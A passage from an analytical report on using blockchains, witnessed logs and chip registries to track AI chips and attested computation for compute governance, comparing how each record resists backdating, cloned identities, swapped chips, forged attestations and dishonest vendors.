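The design protects mainly against dishonest distributors. Zhong and colleagues assume that chip designers, foundries and system builders, such as NVIDIA and TSMC, are trustworthy. Their prototype implemented two of the four ledgers for five organisations, all on a single computer. One organisation ordered the entries for each ledger, using a protocol that tolerates computers that crash but not ones that send false messages. The prototype shows that the programs can run, but not that competing companies would join or that the system could handle millions of chips.

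AMD offers a simpler service for its own products. A customer scans a barcode or enters a serial number and receives a signed "hardware bill of materials", which can include the factory, the production lot, the wafer and the chip's position on the wafer. A second service compares such a document with AMD's records. AMD describes using ordinary digital signatures with keys it manages itself, and does not mention a blockchain.

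AMD's service covers the period from design hand-off to finished silicon, so it does not show who has owned the chip since. AMD is also the only record-keeper. It could sign two different documents for the same serial number, and customers would find out only by comparing them. Publishing a hash of each document in a witnessed log would make this much harder to hide.

### Registries of chips and their owners

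Other proposals aim to enforce rules on AI training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save part of the model they are training, so that inspectors can compare these samples with the owner's account of the work. An owner could evade the scheme by training on chips that the inspectors don't know about, so it also requires a directory of every advanced AI chip and its owner.

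Shavit wants a chip directory that all parties trust, but does not ask for a blockchain. The directory would begin at the factories, because there are few of them. In 2023, fewer than two dozen could make chips at the 14-nanometre generation or better. An international consortium would count their output and follow the wafers to the plants that cut and package them. The last holder would be responsible for any that went missing. Once a chip reached its final owner, the directory would link its permanent identifier to that owner, and inspectors would check random samples of chips.

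Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would hold the latest recorded owner responsible for a diverted chip, which would give every company in the supply chain a reason to watch its customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that owners register their chips and locations with a central regulator and update the entry at each sale. It rates this as feasible within a year. It also proposes registering data centres that have no AI chips yet but could take them, perhaps those of at least one megawatt, enough for about 1,000 H100s.

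A registry that starts today would miss chips already sold. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a census based on chipmakers' sales records. The paper also favours a low threshold for registration, because registering a chip costs little and makes it easier to add oversight later if that type of chip proves more dangerous than expected.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) contains the clearest mention of a blockchain. It proposes two registers. In the first, chipmakers report how many chips they make and who buys them, and inspectors compare the reports with factory logs, customs papers and cloud companies' purchases. The paper says this register "could" use a blockchain to track serial numbers across borders. The second register follows each finished chip's owner, location and declared use.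 The paper specifies a centralised database for this register, where a company might have most to gain from a false entry.

A registry's effectiveness depends on how many chips it covers, which the choice of database does not affect. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that splitting a training run between many sites is inefficient and therefore requires more chips in total. If the registry covers most of the world's supply, anyone who wants to hide such a run has to smuggle or manufacture chips on a large scale.

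### Records of attested computation

A third kind of record covers what chips do. In December 2024, the company EQTY Lab announced Verifiable Compute with Intel and NVIDIA. According to Hedera (2024), whose public ledger the system uses, trusted execution environments on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs produce attestations while an AI model is training or running. EQTY Lab's software combines them into a manifest and anchors it on the ledger with a timestamp. A customer or auditor can later check the attestations and see when the manifest reached the ledger.

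If somebody discovers a flaw in the hardware, the timestamp helps auditors identify attestations that are older than the first key extraction, which they can still trust. Hedera argues that they can trust attestations older than the discovery, but an attacker may have extracted a key before the flaw became public. Suppose an attacker extracts a chip's key on 1 June and researchers publish the method on 1 September. A manifest from May is sound, but one from July may be a forgery. Auditors may never learn the date of the first extraction.

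The marketing for these records claims more than the evidence supports. Hedera's *Bringing trust to AI on next generation hardware from NVIDIA and Intel* (2025) promises "irrefutable proof" of how an AI system operated. It appeared less than a month after TEE.fail, a physical attack that let researchers forge Intel attestations, and it names fifth-generation Xeon processors as the basis of the system. Secret Network, a blockchain project that relies on the same Intel technology, says TEE.fail affects those processors.

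The case study also credits NVIDIA's Blackwell chips with a 400,000-fold improvement over "conventional cryptographic methods", but does not name the methods or describe a test. Hedera has an interest in the product's success, so the figure needs independent measurement. The launch date is also uncertain. In 2024 Hedera expected the product to launch in the first quarter of 2025, but the November 2025 case study says both that EQTY Lab "has launched" it and refers to "its launch in 2026".

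#### Checking attestations on a blockchain

In Verifiable Compute, the ledger timestamps the evidence, but others have to check it. On some blockchains, a program also verifies the attestation, and another program can then act on the result, for example by admitting a new computer to a network.

The company Automata has put a verifier for Intel attestations on 11 public blockchains, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, written by an engineer at a company building a permissionless TEE network. Each check is expensive because every computer that validates the blockchain must repeat it. One way to save money is to run the check elsewhere and submit a zero-knowledge proof, a short proof that a program gave a certain result. zkVerify (2025), which sells this service, claims to cut the fee by more than 90 per cent compared with Ethereum.

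Neither method helps against an extracted key. The TEE.fail researchers submitted a forged attestation to Automata's verifier on a test network, which accepted it. More computers would have accepted it too, since each would have run the same check on the same forgery. A zero-knowledge proof would have correctly shown that the forgery passed. The engineer reports that every network that responded publicly to the attacks either already restricted who could join or began to do so, rather than rely on attestation alone.

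#### Registering where machines are

The Proof of Cloud alliance tries to provide the evidence those networks lacked that a server is in a guarded building. Secret Network and several similar projects started the alliance in October 2025 in response to TEE.fail. Members examine one another's servers and sign a record that links a processor's identifier to a data centre. A customer can then refuse attestations from any processor without such a record. Rezabek and colleagues' paper, also called "Proof of Cloud", describes a cryptographic method that the alliance plans to adopt later.

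zkVerify, which is a member, describes the first ceremony. At the Devconnect conference, members sent random challenges to five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb, checked the Intel attestations that came back and compared hashes of the results. This shows that the machines held valid keys. None of the steps that zkVerify lists for the ceremony involves somebody looking at a machine, although it says members also use audits and visits to facilities. The visits matter more, because an attacker could relay a challenge to a server in a basement.

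The members also describe registry features that outsiders could not yet use. Phala (2025), another founder, says that anyone can confirm the location of its servers and that the system detects relocated hardware immediately. But the engineer's later review found that only the human-witness level of the scheme was working, that the public could not yet search the registry, and that blockchain programs could not consult it. The Proof of Cloud Alliance calls the registry a database that it governs and maintains.

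Registering the processor also does not show where the GPU is. The identifiers belong to Intel and AMD processors, and TEE.fail showed that a report from a GPU in one computer could pass as evidence about another computer.

A cloud company could also vouch for its own machines, without an alliance or a ledger. The engineer explains that anyone could download Google's published firmware, run it on a server at home and get an attestation indistinguishable from one made in Google's data centre, because Google had signed nothing that tied the hardware to its premises. Google seems to have begun to address this. *Flashbots attestation verification now supports Google Cloud 'provenance checks'* announces software that checks where a machine is hosted. Intel has specified a general format in which any operator can sign for particular processors, but had not released the tools when the engineer wrote.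 Rezabek and colleagues also trust the cloud company, reasoning that attacking its own customers would cost it more in lost business than it could gain.

### Five ways to cheat

A working ledger guarantees something quite narrow about an entry e with the timestamp t:

Recorded(e, t) ⇒ somebody with permission had submitted e by time t

It also keeps e unchanged afterwards, but does not establish that e was true. Blockchain engineers call this the oracle problem, and it affects every record of physical objects. The table shows how it applies to five kinds of cheating. The middle column assumes that inspectors visit the owners, as Shavit and Belfield propose.

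| Case | Factory-to-owner ledger | Owner registry with inspections | Attested-computation record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdated record | Prevented, but a new entry can contain a false date | Prevented only if outsiders hold copies or witnesses sign the log | Prevented, but an old report can arrive late |
| Cloned chip identity | Exposed later, if both chips enter the ledger | Exposed later, if both owners register or inspectors find both chips | Recorded as true |
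| Chip swapped after registration | Exposed later, if someone checks the chip's identifier | Exposed later, if inspectors pick that chip | Recorded as true, unless the reader knows which chip to expect |
| Forged attestation from an extracted key | Outside the design, which uses no attestations | Recorded as true if the check is remote | Recorded as true |
| Dishonest vendor at provisioning | Recorded as true | False certificates exposed by a count of chips, copied keys recorded as true | Recorded as true |

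Blockchains are most useful against backdated records. If a foundry skips a test in March, it cannot go back in December and add the missing entry to the March blocks. It can still write in December that it did the test in March, but readers would see that the entry was nine months late and have reason to question it.

A blockchain timestamp proves only that an attestation existed by a certain date, so an owner could save a genuine attestation and record it months later. A verifier can prevent this by using the hash of the newest block as the random challenge, since nobody could have known that hash before the block existed. If the chip signs a report containing the hash and the report enters the next block ten minutes later, the chip must have signed it within those ten minutes. This assumes that the chip's key is still secret.

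A blockchain ledger can help a buyer detect a cloned chip identity. Suppose the ledger lists chip 4417 as the property of a company in Singapore, and a counterfeiter puts the same number on a cheaper chip and offers it to a second buyer. When the buyer tries to confirm the purchase, the ledger shows that the seller never owned chip 4417. The buyer then knows something is wrong, but not which chip is genuine.

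This works because an honest buyer checks the ledger. If the company in Singapore is itself the smuggler, it can send the real chip abroad and keep the clone to show inspectors. Records of computation have a similar weakness, because two machines with the same key both produce valid entries. Someone reading the records carefully might notice if one chip appeared to do 40 hours of work in a day.

If an owner replaces a registered chip without updating the ledger, the entry becomes false. Only a visit can reveal this, but few visits are needed. Belfield expects random audits to be enough because a large training run needs so many chips, and the sampling formula used earlier for dismantled chips supports him. If an owner has moved 5 per cent of its chips elsewhere, inspectors who ask to see 60 registered chips at random have about a 95 per cent chance of finding one missing, and they leave the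 chips intact. The calculation fails if the owner can pass off a clone as the missing chip, which is why Shavit lists a permanent chip identifier among the main requirements.

An attacker with an extracted key can fill an attested-computation record with false reports, and the ledger will preserve them with accurate timestamps. Proof of Cloud, a registry of machines in guarded buildings, would stop some of these attacks. It would refuse an attacker who bought an unregistered server and extracted its key. The attacker would instead have to reach a registered machine in a guarded building. If that attack succeeded, the registry would make the forged reports more convincing.

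A dishonest vendor is hardest to guard against at provisioning, because the vendor writes the first entry in the record and every later entry refers back to it. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay on supply chains for secure hardware, names copied keys and false certificates as dangers, the same two described in the section on vendors' keys.

A public record makes it easier to compare the number of certificates with an independent count of chips. The vendor could leave false certificates out of the record, so customers have to refuse any certificate that is not in it. The comparison cannot detect a copied key, because copying a key adds no certificate. Flashbots also points out that a hardware trojan must leave some physical trace in the chip, whereas a copied key may leave none.

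Its suggested remedy is for the chip to generate its key only after it reaches the buyer. As many as ten parties may handle a chip on its way from the factory, and none of them could copy a key that did not yet exist. Witnesses could watch the chip generate the key and then record the public half. The ledger's first entry would then be based on something other than the vendor's word, though the witnesses would still rely on the chip's circuits to keep the private half secret.

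### Rivals who accept no single record-keeper

Supporters of a shared ledger can accept all of this and still argue that rivals may never agree on who should keep the record. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) consider it extremely difficult to find or create a body that all the major powers would trust to verify AI agreements. They use this difficulty to argue for tamper-proof monitoring hardware on each chip, but it applies equally to a registry.

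The argument for blockchain records is strongest when the records are used to assign blame. If the last recorded holder is responsible for a missing chip, a record-keeper who can alter the entry can shift responsibility from a domestic company to a foreign one. If each government held a copy, both would see the change, and both would also see when two companies claimed the same chip. These benefits do not depend on every entry being true. A company that signed a false entry cannot later deny having made it, so the entry is useful evidence once an inspector finds the truth.

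A witnessed log provides most of the same benefits. Suppose a neutral body runs the log, each of two rival states runs a witness, and all readers require both witnesses' signatures. By the formula in the previous section, the operator would need help from 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 dishonest witnesses to show different histories to different readers, so both rivals would have to take part.

Blockchains can also settle the order of conflicting entries without a central operator. Digital money needs this because a coin exists only as an entry, which its owner could otherwise spend twice. A chip, however, is a physical object. Its owner could sell chip 4417 to two buyers but deliver it to only one, and an honest buyer would not confirm a delivery that never came. If both buyers did confirm, an inspector could check who had the chip.

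The remaining difference is how easily records can be censored. The operator of a log could refuse to record a sale to a company in one of the states, leaving the seller liable for a chip it no longer had. A ledger run by several states makes this harder but not impossible. If each entry needs five votes from seven members, any three members can block it.

A witnessed log would be enough for AMD's documents, because only AMD can write them. It would probably also be enough for Verifiable Compute, since dated signatures from witnesses would show when a manifest existed. Proof of Cloud relies mainly on its members' signatures and visits, and an ordinary log could publish the results. The case for a blockchain is strongest for a treaty registry, if a state would otherwise refuse to sign because its rival might control the log. Running a shared ledger would probably cost little compared with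 the inspections, which a treaty would need with either kind of record.
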